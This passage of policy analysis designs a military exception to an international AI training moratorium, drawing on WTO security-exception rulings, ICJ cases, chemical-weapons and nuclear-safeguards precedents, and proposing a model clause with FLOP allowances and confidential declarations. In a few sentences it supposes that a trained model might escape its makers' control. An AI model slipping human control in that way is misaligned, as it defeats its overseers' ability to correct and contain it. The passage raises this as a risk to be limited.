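The United States has since tried twice to change the rule, and *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, a 2026 blog post, compares the two attempts. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed that a country harmed by a security measure should seek compensation instead of a ruling that the measure was illegal. WTO law already allows this through a non-violation complaint, in which a country argues that it has lost a benefit it could reasonably expect from the treaty, even though nobody broke a rule. If it wins, the other country can keep its measure but should offer something in return, such as lower tariffs on other goods.

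In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed that WTO members adopt a binding interpretation of Article XXI. Each member would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances was present. A panel would only "note the invocation" in its report. Adopting the interpretation would require a three-quarters majority of the members. According to the blog post, the proposal does not make clear whether Washington still supports compensation claims. Without them, a country that lost trade because of another's security measure would have no remedy.

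The American argument has some support in the drafting history. When Australia asked in 1947 whether the treaty's dispute procedures would apply to the security exception, the American delegate replied that nobody could accuse a member of violating the treaty by acting under the exception, but a country harmed by the action could still seek "redress of some kind". That is close to what the Biden administration proposed. The panel in the Russian case cited the same exchange as evidence that the exception was open to review. Both readings are possible because the delegate did not say who would decide whether an action came under the exception.

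The United States also argues that litigation over security is futile because no government will withdraw a measure it believes it needs for its safety. This is probably right about the most serious cases, but it is less convincing for the steel tariffs, which also hit allies such as Norway. The United States itself helped make the litigation futile by disabling the court that would have heard the appeals.

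China's position is closer to the panels'. In the Russian case it argued that a panel could review an invocation, though with "extreme caution", and that members must invoke the exception in good faith. In December 2022 it filed a WTO complaint against American export controls on advanced chips, and Washington replied that national security was not a suitable matter for WTO dispute settlement. If the two countries brought these positions to talks on a moratorium, the United States would want a self-judging clause and China might accept limited review. But China took its position when the measures under review were Russian or American, and it might not accept a panel's review of a Chinese military data centre.

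### What the International Court of Justice has reviewed

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has ruled on clauses with and without the word "considers". In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the relevant treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours and imposed a trade embargo. The judges noted that the treaty lacked GATT's phrase "which it considers" and concluded that the court could decide what was necessary. They found that the clause did not justify the mining. They found that it did not justify the embargo either, because the United States had criticised the same Nicaraguan policies for years and there was no evidence that these had become a threat to its essential security by May 1985, when the embargo began.

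The court took a similar approach in *Certain Iranian Assets* in 2023. It allowed the United States some discretion under another treaty that lacks the word "considers", but was not convinced that an order freezing Iranian assets had been necessary for American security.

*Djibouti v. France* (2008) concerned a clause closer to a self-judging one. Djibouti had asked for a French investigation file on the death of a French judge. A treaty between the two countries let either refuse such a request if it "considers" that complying would probably harm its security or other essential interests. France refused because the file contained intelligence documents throughout. The court held that this wording gave France very wide discretion, but that France still had to act in good faith and for reasons the treaty allowed. It found that France's reasons were allowed, but that France had broken a separate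 duty to explain them to Djibouti.

*Nicaragua* gives the American position some support, since the judges there treated "which it considers" as an important difference. The panel in the Russian case did not rely on that judgment because it concerned a treaty without those words. *Djibouti v. France* supports the panels' position, because the court reviewed France's good faith even though the clause had no list of circumstances to check. If a moratorium uses only the word "considers", a court with jurisdiction will therefore probably allow some review. Drafters who want to exclude review need to do so explicitly, as in the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru, where a footnote requires a tribunal to find that the security exception applies whenever a party invokes it.

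### State A's run under three wordings

Suppose that a moratorium gives an independent panel the power to hear complaints, and that State B complains about State A's cyber-defence run. What the panel could ask depends on which clause the negotiators chose:

| Question | Fully self-judging | Article XXI as panels read it | Fully reviewable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has State A invoked the exception for this run? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
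| Is there a war or emergency? | No | Yes | Only if the clause requires one |
| What security interest is at stake? | No | Yes, in outline | Yes, in detail |
| Could the run plausibly protect it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would a smaller model be enough? | No | No | Yes |

Under a fully self-judging clause like the one in the Peru agreement, the panel would record that State A had invoked the exception and promptly dismiss the complaint. It would have to do the same if the agency were training a general-purpose model a hundred times larger. The clause would still be slightly better for State B than a scope exclusion, because invoking it would at least reveal the training run.

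State A would probably lose in peacetime under the emergency provision of Article XXI. The two states are rivals, but they trade, keep embassies in each other's capitals and have recently joined the same moratorium, so their relations are not near breakdown. The looser definition from the Russian case might help State A. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a 2019 blog post, argued that "heightened tension or crisis" was a low standard and that any of the military operations the United States was then conducting would meet it.

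If State B's hackers had shut down part of State A's power grid and both states had recalled their ambassadors, State A would have a much better case. It could say plainly that it wants to protect its electricity and water supplies from foreign attack, and a model that finds weaknesses in networks is a plausible way to do that. The panel could not ask whether the agency needed so much computation, or whether the model might be dangerous. A contractor that used the same exception to train a commercial chatbot would probably fail, as Saudi Arabia did over beoutQ.

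An emergency test in a moratorium would permit dangerous training when relations were at their worst and State B was most likely to mistake a defensive model for an offensive one. It would also forbid State A to prepare its defences before an attack, when preparation would be most useful.

Negotiators could replace the emergency with another circumstance, but they would have to choose it carefully. Article XXI also covers supplies for "a military establishment", and the services agreement covers services that provision one. A moratorium that borrowed this wording would exempt almost any model that a defence ministry ordered, in peace or war, even if a private company trained it. A panel could check whether the ministry had ordered the model, but if it had, the exception would apply. The choice of listed circumstances may therefore matter more than the words "which it considers".

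A fully reviewable clause would drop "considers" and allow only runs that are in fact necessary. The panel could then ask what State A knew about the threat, whether engineers could repair the networks with existing models, and why a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the moratorium already allows with approval, would not be enough. State A would find this last question hard to answer, because a truthful reply might disclose unrepaired weaknesses in its power stations. The exception might give State A no advantage over applying for a case-by-case authorisation under the MIRI draft, so an agency able to accept this much scrutiny would have little need for it.

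### The right to withhold information

Negotiators could easily overlook paragraph (a) of Article XXI because it seems to protect only secrets. Combined with paragraph (b), it can leave a reviewer able to ask questions that the state does not have to answer.

When Ukraine complained that Russia had not identified the emergency or explained how the restrictions protected its security, Russia replied that paragraph (a) freed it from any duty to explain further. Ukraine objected that a state could not use its right to secrecy to escape its burden of proof. The panel did not have to settle the point, because it found what it needed in UN resolutions and other public documents. The judges in the American cases did not need secret information either. The panel in the Hong Kong case rejected the argument that paragraph (a) shows paragraph (b) to be entirely self-judging, but it did not say what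 should happen when a state withholds the facts its defence depends on.

A moratorium would raise that problem in nearly every case. Tariffs and closed borders are public, and the exporters who lose money from them complain, but State A's run would take place inside a guarded building. If the moratorium copied paragraph (a), the agency could refuse to disclose the size of the run, the data, the test results and even whether it had trained anything. The panel might know from public sources that there was an emergency, but without any information about the model, it could not judge whether the run was a plausible response.

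It would then have to decide how to treat State A's silence. If it gave State A the benefit of the doubt, the clause would be self-judging in practice, even if the text provided for review. If it ruled against State A for failing to prove its case, State A would have to disclose its secret or lose the exception. International courts have been wary of inferring much from such a refusal. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the ICJ declined to draw any conclusions from this beyond those supported by what the ships had done.

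Drafters can avoid the problem by specifying in advance what happens when a state withholds information. The moratorium could let a state keep any secret it likes, but deny it the exception unless it has shown certain facts to somebody, perhaps through a confidential declaration. State A could then keep its secrets, but its right to do so would not excuse its training run.

### Where the trade analogy fails

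The steel panel worked from January 2019 to December 2022, according to 小林. State A's 10,000 chips could finish the cyber-defence run in six days, and more than 200 runs of that size in the time the panel took. Even a quick panel would rule long after the training ended.

A late ruling is still useful in a trade dispute, because a government that loses can repeal its tariff immediately and trade then recovers. WTO remedies mostly cover only future trade, so exporters rarely recover their earlier losses, and some will have gone bankrupt. But the harm is limited and largely financial, and it stops growing when the measure ends.

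A ruling made after a model has been trained cannot restore the situation that the moratorium was meant to preserve. A panel could order State A to delete the parameters, but even if State A did so in front of inspectors, State B could not be sure that State A had not kept a copy. If the model had already escaped its makers' control, the order would come too late to matter. A late ruling could still be useful if State A planned to retrain the model or use it for attack, because the panel could forbid that.

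Compensation is even less suitable. Under the Biden administration's proposal, a country harmed by a security measure gets something of equal value in return. The obvious equivalent for State B would be permission to carry out a forbidden training run of its own. That might restore the balance between the two rivals, but it would add a second dangerous model, and other countries would bear part of the risk from both without compensation.

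The incentives for restraint also differ between trade rules and a moratorium. The panel in the Russian case noted that most governments that had invoked the emergency provision had done so in armed conflicts or acute crises, not to protect their industries. That record gives some support to a self-judging clause, but it comes from a system in which every government trades constantly and would suffer if everyone abused the exception. A moratorium might depend on two governments, and either could gain a lasting military advantage from a single training run.

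A review meant to prevent harm has to take place before training starts, and the state has to wait for the result. WTO panels cannot order a member to suspend a measure while the case is pending. The ICJ can, and in 1984 it took a month to order the United States to stop mining Nicaragua's ports. State A could finish five of its training runs in that time. Members of the WTO agreed that others could complain about their security measures afterwards, and the United States has not accepted even that. State A would have to accept a delay before it could act, and an intelligence agency that expects an attack next week will not want to wait a month for permission to prepare.

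## Writing limits into a military exception

Reviewing an exempt training run after it has finished cannot undo it, and few intelligence agencies would wait for a ruling before they start. Negotiators can get some of the protection that prior review would offer by writing limits into the exception itself, especially limits that an inspector can check without knowing what the model is for. Treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear material, ship pollution and greenhouse gases have all had to set terms for armed forces, with very different results.

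### The one-tonne ceiling on chemical agents

An army that expects a gas attack needs small amounts of the gas to test its masks, detectors and antidotes. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids chemical weapons, but it lets members produce even the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and mustard gas, within limits. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the limits for these agents, which are listed in Schedule 1. A member may use them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in quantities it can justify for those purposes. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time, and acquire no more than one tonne in any year.

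The convention is just as specific about where production may take place. A member must use a "single small-scale facility", where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The member may not set up the production lines to run continuously. One other facility may produce up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare anything, but this exemption does not cover protective work. The smallest military projects therefore face closer supervision than the smallest medical ones, whereas most defence ministries would want the reverse from an AI moratorium.

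No public evidence suggests that a member has used its declared facility to build an arsenal. The worst known breaches happened outside these facilities. International investigators found that Syria used sarin after it joined in 2013, and Britain accused Russia of using a novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. A state that wants an illegal arsenal has little reason to build it where inspectors come regularly. But the exception helps to expose such a state, because the state can't claim that an undeclared sarin plant is for permitted work.

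One tonne is tiny compared with the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members declared, the last of which they destroyed in 2023. The ceiling works because the harm from a chemical arsenal grows roughly with its size, so an army cannot fight a war with the amount the convention lets it keep. Nobody knows whether the danger from AI training grows in the same way. A single run might produce a model that escapes its makers' control, so a cap on training would lower the risk, but the training it permits could still be dangerous.

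### A yearly allowance and one site

For AI, the equivalent of the one-tonne ceiling is a yearly allowance of FLOP for exempt training. The convention limits both what a member acquires in a year and what it holds, and exempt training needs both limits too. Suppose State A may perform 2×10^24 FLOP of exempt training in each calendar year. It could use one year's allowance in late December and the next in early January, training a single model with 4×10^24 FLOP within a week. Another 10^24 the following January would complete its cyber-defence run in little more than a year. If the allowance applied to any twelve-month period, the run would take two years. To prevent the run altogether, negotiators would have to cap the total FLOP used to train any one model.

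The definitions in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would close some of the easier ways around an allowance. Large searches for the best training settings count as training, and every low-precision operation counts in full, so State A could not halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

The convention's limit on reaction vessels may be even more useful, because it restricts what a facility can physically produce. An H100-equivalent at half its peak 8-bit speed performs about 3×10^22 operations a year, so about 320 of them could use up a yearly allowance of 10^25 FLOP, and about 63 could use up 2×10^24. Even if the agency ran 320 chips at full speed all year, it would exceed the larger allowance only twofold. State A's existing site has 10,000 chips and could exceed it thirtyfold at half speed, so inspectors would have to be confident that the chips were idle or doing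 other work for nearly the whole year.

State A could get around these limits by building a second site in secret, as Syria hid part of its chemical weapons programme. It could also argue that it needs far more chips to run the finished model than to train it, which might well be true of a model that searches a whole country's networks. The answer would be to run the model at an ordinary declared facility, under the lighter inspections that the draft allows for sensitive sites, but an agency that wants to hide the model's existence would resist that.

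### Purposes, transfers and notice

The convention's list of purposes restricts members partly because it is narrow. The text published by India's national authority, NACWC, defines protective purposes as those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons". The purpose also implies a limit on quantity, since testing masks does not require a hundred tonnes of sarin.

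An AI moratorium could have a similar list, with entries such as finding and repairing weaknesses in a state's own networks. This would rule out a contractor's chatbot or a general planning assistant. But State A could justify almost any amount of general training by saying that its cyber-defence model must first learn to read, write and program. A list of purposes is therefore much less effective without a numerical limit on training. It also works better if it names what is permitted rather than what is forbidden, because anything the drafters failed to foresee then stays banned. The chemical schedules show how a list can lag behind events. Members added novichoks to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after the Salisbury attack, although the convention's general ban already covered their use as weapons.

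A member may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member and only for the permitted purposes. Both states must notify the convention's secretariat 30 days beforehand, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals on. An equivalent rule for AI would forbid transferring an exempt model to civilian use. It would have to cover copies of the parameters, training data that the model generates and new training methods, though the methods would probably still leak through the engineers who learned them.

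Members must also describe a new facility at least 180 days before it opens. At least 90 days before each year begins, they forecast which chemicals they will make, how much and why. Within 90 days after the year ends, they report what they actually did. State A could accept a yearly forecast more easily than notice of each run, because a forecast does not reveal when training will start. State A could also forecast its full allowance every year, and State B would then learn nothing from the forecast. State B would learn more from notice of each run. The MIRI draft already requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips between sites, so requiring similar notice for a training run would not be a new kind of burden.

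### Nuclear fuel for submarines

The military exception to international nuclear checks does not limit how much material a state can exempt. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are checks that these states do not divert uranium or plutonium from peaceful use. The treaty does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines, but navies keep their reactor designs secret. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement therefore lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than weapons.

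Under the terms reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the state must tell the IAEA about the activity. It must make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards do not apply, and that it is not breaking an earlier promise to use the material only for peaceful purposes. The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

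The IAEA adopted this wording in 1971, and by September 2026 no state had completed an arrangement under it. Australia is the furthest along. It plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with the United States and Britain. According to a statement by the EU (2025), Australia and the IAEA were still discussing the arrangement's structure and content in November 2025. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) promised that the arrangement would go to the IAEA's Board "for appropriate action" once Australia and the IAEA's staff had agreed on it. It did not specify whether the Board could reject the arrangement.

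China has repeatedly put the Australian plan on the Board's agenda. A paper the IAEA circulated in 2025 sets out the main objection, which is that two nuclear powers would give weapon-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons, outside safeguards. Brazil, by contrast, plans to use low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb without further enrichment. Since 2022 it has been negotiating "Special Procedures" under a similar article in its own safeguards agreement. Australia has a stake in those talks, and *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, welcomes them and defends every member's right to discuss such matters with the IAEA in confidence.

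Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, counts South Korea as the third country without nuclear weapons to seek nuclear-powered submarines. By early September, about a decade before it hopes to launch its first boat, South Korea had formally notified the IAEA that it wanted talks on a safeguards arrangement, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In November, the IAEA said in its first report on the project that it was satisfied with South Korea's cooperation, and the talks will continue in 2027, according to 이 (2026) in *李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?*.

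An AI clause on this model would require State A to tell the technical body how many chips it was taking out of inspection, for how long and for how much training. The technical body would agree on the procedure with State A without judging the purpose. Chips that State A had imported on a promise of civilian use could not go to the exempt site. The clause would prevent undeclared and open-ended exemptions while protecting nearly everything an intelligence agency wants to hide, so such an agency would probably like this precedent best.

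State B should like it much less. Paragraph 14 applies to weapon-grade fuel just as it does to Brazil's low-enriched uranium, so a copy of it would cover a general-purpose model of any size. The safeguards also rely on inspectors being able to measure a submarine's fuel when the submarine retires and check that none is missing. But when State A's chips come back under inspection, inspectors cannot tell what they were used to compute, and the agency keeps the model. An arrangement for training would therefore need a limit that holds while the chips are out of inspection, such as a low cap on their number.

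Timing is another difference. A state can tolerate five years of talks over a submarine that takes a decade to build, but State A's training run takes six days. Negotiators would therefore have to settle the arrangement in the moratorium itself and let each run proceed once the state gives notice.

The standard safeguards agreement contains a numerical limit in a different clause, and it suggests how to deal with better algorithms. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium from safeguards. Uranium counts toward this limit according to how useful it is for a weapon. At an enrichment of 20% or more, the amount counted is the weight times the enrichment, so 10 kg at 90% counts as 9 kg. Below 20%, it is the weight times five times the square of the enrichment, so 10 kg at 10% counts as 0.5 kg.

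An operation also becomes more useful for training as algorithms improve, but there is no agreed measure of an algorithm's quality to put in such a formula. Negotiators could instead define the allowance as a multiple of the strict threshold, so that it falls whenever the technical body lowers the threshold. However, the United States or China could use its veto on the Executive Council to keep the threshold high and protect its own allowance. A safer rule would cut the allowance automatically every year unless the Council agreed by consensus to keep it, so that a veto would let the cut go ahead.

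### Clauses without a number

MARPOL, the 1973 treaty on pollution from ships, is looser. Article 3 exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, but each country must still ensure that they act consistently with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable". The country's measures must not impair the ships' operations. In practice, each navy largely decides for itself what this duty requires.

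In the United States, Congress made the duty firmer by setting a deadline. In 1987 it ordered the navy to stop dumping plastic at sea by the end of 1993. The navy could not do so in time, so Congress moved the deadline to the end of 1998 for surface ships and 2008 for submarines. The navy then fitted its surface ships with machines that melt plastic waste into discs for storage, though the treaty's wording would have let it wait much longer.

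A similar clause could not stop State A's training run, because a limit on training impairs the operations of an agency that wants to train. The clause might work for duties that allow the training to go ahead, such as protecting the finished model against theft or testing it for dangerous behaviour. The agency could still skip a test by calling it impracticable, so the clause should at least require the agency to give a reason.

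Climate agreements have left some military activity out of their accounts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set targets for industrialised countries' total emissions. The Pentagon worried about the effect on its operations, and American negotiators secured a decision that kept emissions from "multilateral operations" under the UN Charter out of national totals, though the United States never ratified the protocol. The exemption was narrower than the blanket one for armed forces that campaigners often describe. Governments had to report the excluded emissions separately, and emissions from ordinary bases and exercises at home still counted.

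The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no military exemption, but each country sets its own target and can choose whether that target covers its armed forces. The reporting rules also let governments combine figures to protect "confidential business and military information". In 2022 Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, two British organisations, estimated that the world's armed forces cause about 5.5% of global emissions, but they had to fill large gaps in the official data.

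Leaving military training out of the totals that states report under a moratorium would not stop any of that training. Copying the Kyoto wording would also encourage allies to call a joint training run a collective defence operation and keep it out of every country's totals. Only the Kyoto decision's separate report is worth keeping, because State B can hardly judge the danger from exempt training without knowing how much there is. The Paris rules suggest that State A would try to combine the figure for exempt training with other figures, so the moratorium should require states to report it on its own.

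### A model clause

The following clause is written to fit the MIRI draft. It combines a numerical allowance, A, from the chemical model with the secrecy of paragraph 14.

> 1. A Party that meets every condition below may exceed the Strict Threshold when it trains a model for its armed forces or intelligence agencies, and may withhold the code and data that Article IV would otherwise require it to show. The limits on research and on further training of existing models still apply.
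> 2. In any twelve months, the Party shall perform no more than *A* FLOP of training under this Article, including experiments and failed runs. The total training behind any one model shall not exceed *A* FLOP. *A* halves each year unless the Executive Council decides otherwise by consensus.
> 3. The Party shall carry out this training at one declared facility, which shall contain no more AI chips than it needs to perform *A* FLOP in a year at half their peak speed.
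> 4. The Party shall train models under this Article only to find and repair weaknesses in networks on its own territory, or to detect attacks on them.
> 5. The Party shall notify the technical body of the size and dates of each run at least 30 days before it starts, and report its total training under this Article every year.
> 6. The Party shall not transfer the model to civilian users or to another state. It shall not use the model, its outputs or the methods developed for it to train a model outside this Article.
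> 7. The Party shall follow this Agreement's rules on security and testing so far as practicable, and give the technical body its reasons for any departure.
> 8. Any training that does not meet these conditions is a prohibited training run.

The last sentence of paragraph 1 keeps the limit on further training in place, a provision that drafters could easily miss. Companies have openly released models about as large as the one State A wants. If the exception also lifted the limit on further training, State A could take such a model and add 2×10^24 FLOP of training on network data. It would probably get a better cyber-defence model than the one it planned, and would use less than half the computation. Under the limit, State A can add at most 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model, the same as any civilian developer.

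Paragraph 6 forbids the agency from giving its model to an electricity company, but the agency may run the model itself and send the company the repairs. This is less convenient for State A, especially if thousands of companies need help. But it also keeps the model out of thousands of offices, which matters because an attacker could use the model to find weaknesses just as well.

### State A under two allowances

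The table shows how the clause would treat State A's run of 5×10^24 FLOP under a small and a large allowance, in the first year:

| | A = 2×10^24 FLOP | A = 10^25 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the run | Two and a half times too large | Half the allowance |
| Training in stages over several years | Forbidden by the cap on any one model | Unnecessary |
| Chips at the exempt site | About 63 | About 320 |
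| Time for the run | Not allowed at any speed | About six months |
| Purpose | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Notice | Irrelevant | 30 days |

Under the small allowance, the size limit determines what State A can do. State A could train a model with 2×10^24 FLOP, which would keep its 63 chips busy for a whole year, or adapt an existing model within the ordinary limits. It could also wait for better algorithms, so how tightly the allowance constrains it depends heavily on whether the research ban works. If the computation needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the planned model would need only 2×10^24 FLOP after about six months. If the ban cut progress to a tenth of that pace, the wait would be about five years, and the yearly halving would have shrunk the allowance long before then.

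Under the large allowance, the limit on chips becomes the main constraint. State A could do its run lawfully, but it would take six months rather than six days, and the other 9,680 chips would have to stay under normal inspection. Experiments and failed attempts would also count against the allowance. If they took as much computation as the final run, the whole project would last a year. After that, the allowance would fall to 5×10^24 FLOP, which is just enough for the final run.

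An agency that fears an attack next month would call this useless. It might ask for 1,000 chips, which could finish the run in 58 days. State B would then face a site able to perform 3×10^25 FLOP a year, three times the allowance, and would need some assurance that the chips were not training for the rest of the time. However the exception is worded, each extra chip makes it more useful in an emergency and harder to check.

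The purpose condition would not stop State A's run under either allowance. It would matter if the agency later used the model to break into State B's networks, but State B would first have to trace the attack to that model. No one could tell from the chips whether State A was instead using its large allowance for a general-purpose assistant. The clause would therefore constrain State A mainly through its numbers, and negotiators should set A on the assumption that the state will use all of it to train the most dangerous model it can.

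### Are equal allowances fair?

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the same one-tonne ceiling, whatever the size of its army. Equal allowances are attractive in an AI moratorium because they are easy to defend in public and neither rival can use the exception to outspend the other. Unequal allowances have a poor record. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let the United States and Britain each have five tons of battleships for every three of Japan's. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

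But equal computation does not produce equally capable models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the entire gap came from better algorithms, and algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, China would need about 2.8 times as much computation to train an equally capable model. With an allowance of 10^25 FLOP, China could then train only what the United States could train with about 3.5×10^24, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably call that unfair.

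That calculation probably exaggerates China's disadvantage, because part of the American lead comes from having more and better chips. Equal allowances would largely remove this part of the lead from exempt training, since China could easily equip a site with 320 H100-equivalents. The United States, rather than China, might therefore object. Giving China a larger allowance to make up for weaker algorithms would be hard to justify to Washington and would allow more dangerous training. A smaller allowance for both countries would reduce the absolute advantage either could gain, and is easier to defend than any ratio.

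Alliances complicate this further. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO. If each state were allowed 10^25 FLOP, NATO's 32 members would have a total of 3.2×10^26, while China would have 10^25. The ban on transfers would stop the members from sharing models, but allied agencies could still divide the work and share what they learned. China would probably insist on one allowance for the whole alliance, and smaller members would then have to ask Washington for a share.

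If only the United States and China received an allowance, states outside the two rival camps would object that it privileged the countries that had built the most dangerous models. If each of the UN's 193 members received 10^25 FLOP a year, the exception would permit about 2×10^27 FLOP a year in total and as many as 193 secret projects. Most states would not use it at first, just as few countries have sought nuclear submarines, but the Australian, Brazilian and South Korean programmes show that interest can spread. Negotiators could cap the total exempt training of all members, for example at 10^26 FLOP a year. If claimants split that total equally, ten would get 10^25 FLOP each and twenty would get half as much, so every state already using the exception would have a reason to keep others from claiming it.

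## Declaring classified training runs in confidence

The model clause requires State A to tell the technical body the size and dates of each exempt run, but State A doesn't have to publish them. It can report them in a confidential declaration, which only certain people may read, under rules against disclosure. State B will want the declaration to include enough detail to judge the danger, while State A's intelligence agency will want to leave out anything that helps an attacker.

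### What Article IV asks for

The MIRI draft already has reporting rules for the medium-sized runs it permits, and negotiators would probably start from them. Scher and colleagues would require the state to report all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total computation before any run above 10^22 FLOP. The technical body's staff may read the data under supervision, and a log records who has looked at it. Inspectors representing the United States and China must approve the run in writing at the site, and they may not remove data or storage devices. The technical body can also ask for the finished model and for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It shares information about declared runs with the United States and China so that each can check them independently.

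State A's agency would object most strongly to showing its data. To train a model that repairs the country's networks, it would probably use maps of those networks and samples of malicious code that it had caught State B's hackers using. The maps would show State B what to attack, and the samples would show which of its own operations State A had discovered. Scher and colleagues expect some training data to be classified, and they intend the supervision and logging to protect it. But neither logging nor the ban on removing storage devices can prevent an inspector from remembering what was in a file.

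The code is less sensitive, though it would show how the agency trains its models and might contain a contractor's trade secrets. A checkpoint is more sensitive than either, because it is a working copy of the model that an attacker could use. Handing over checkpoints would defeat much of the purpose of stopping inspectors from removing data, unless the technical body examined the checkpoints only at the site.

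The estimate of total computation is the least sensitive disclosure, since it reveals little about what the model is for. Giving notice of the dates is riskier. If State B knows that State A's defences will improve in September, it has a reason to attack before then.

If State A and State B were the United States and China, the agency would not accept sharing information with them. The draft does not specify which information the technical body must share, so the agency would have to assume that its rival might receive all of it.

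Another version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives secrets much more protection. Under its *Article IV*, the international agency shares nothing about a declared run unless it finds a violation, in which case it must give every member enough information to judge for itself. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the state may start training, although the agency can extend the deadline. State A could accept this more easily, but State B would have to trust the agency's staff to recognise a violation and report it.

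### How existing treaties protect declarations

Governments have given each other military secrets under treaty rules for decades. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has the most detailed rules. Its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the OPCW to requesting information it needs, and limits access to confidential information to staff whose work requires it. A state can keep plans and photographs locked at its own facility. The OPCW must also give the state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about its territory.

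A state chooses the confidentiality level of the information it provides. OPCW (2017) sets three levels: Restricted if disclosure would be prejudicial, Protected if it may cause substantial damage, and Highly Protected if it would cause serious damage. A state may not use these levels to hide a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A rival can receive even a declaration with the highest confidentiality label, because the annex requires the OPCW to send members the declarations they need to be sure that others are complying. The rules therefore mainly protect secrets from the public and companies. If a moratorium copied them, State B would routinely receive State A's declaration, so State A would have to leave out anything it wanted to keep from State B.

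The IAEA has stricter rules on sharing information with rival states. Under its standard safeguards agreement, it may give specific information about a state's nuclear material to its Board and to staff who need it, but not to other governments in general. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access. According to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a guide by the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), states must update their declarations by 15 May each year and submit a "null declaration" if nothing has changed. A moratorium should also require null declarations, because a state hiding a new training run would then have to make a statement that State B could later prove false, instead of staying silent.

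Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union shared secrets with each other but kept them from everyone else, the opposite of the IAEA's rules. They exchanged the coordinates and diagrams of their nuclear sites in a separate agreement, which they kept from the public. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* explains that the Soviet Union wanted this secrecy, while the United States did not normally classify such information about its own sites. For missile silos, they gave coordinates only to the nearest minute, or within about two kilometres, although FAS notes that an inspecting side could ask for more if it couldn't tell two facilities apart. They also exchanged data from missile flight tests, which the recipient could not publish without agreement under the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric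 Information*.

The START exchange worked partly because each country held similar secrets about the other. It also covered weapons that were mostly visible to satellites anyway. If State B had no exempt run of its own, it would risk little by leaking State A's declaration.

### The American national-security exclusion

The United States protects secrets from the IAEA by leaving them out of its declaration. Its Additional Protocol excludes activities of "direct national security significance", along with related places and information. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009) note in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* that the United States can invoke this exclusion unilaterally and without justifying it to anyone. The exclusion covers contractors' facilities as well as military bases.

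Congress then wrote the exclusion into law. The U.S. Code's *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* forbids the government to declare under the protocol, or let the IAEA inspect, any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. American officials must accompany inspectors at all times, and at least every five years the president must order counterintelligence assessments of the sites inspectors may visit. The Senate or the full Congress could well demand similar terms for a moratorium.

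China and Russia would also have their own precedents. As Uribe and colleagues show, both countries removed the articles on inspector access from their protocols and limited most of their declarations to nuclear work involving countries without nuclear weapons. Russia also added a security exclusion much like the American one.

These precedents are weaker than they look. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets all three countries have nuclear weapons, and they accepted the protocols voluntarily, so the exclusions hide activities that the treaty permits. In a moratorium, the same exclusion would hide training that the agreement restricts. State B would learn nothing about State A's run, and State A would not have to admit that it had withheld anything. This goes further than the right to withhold information in trade law, where a state must at least answer a complaint.

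### Leaks from the OPCW and spying in Iraq

The OPCW's rules failed after its investigation of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018. In May 2019 a website published an unauthorised assessment by an OPCW inspector that contradicted the organisation's conclusions. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that the inspector had given university professors a USB drive containing Highly Protected files and sent them drafts from his personal Gmail account. A second inspector had kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff after leaving the organisation. The investigators could not establish who had given the assessment to the website.

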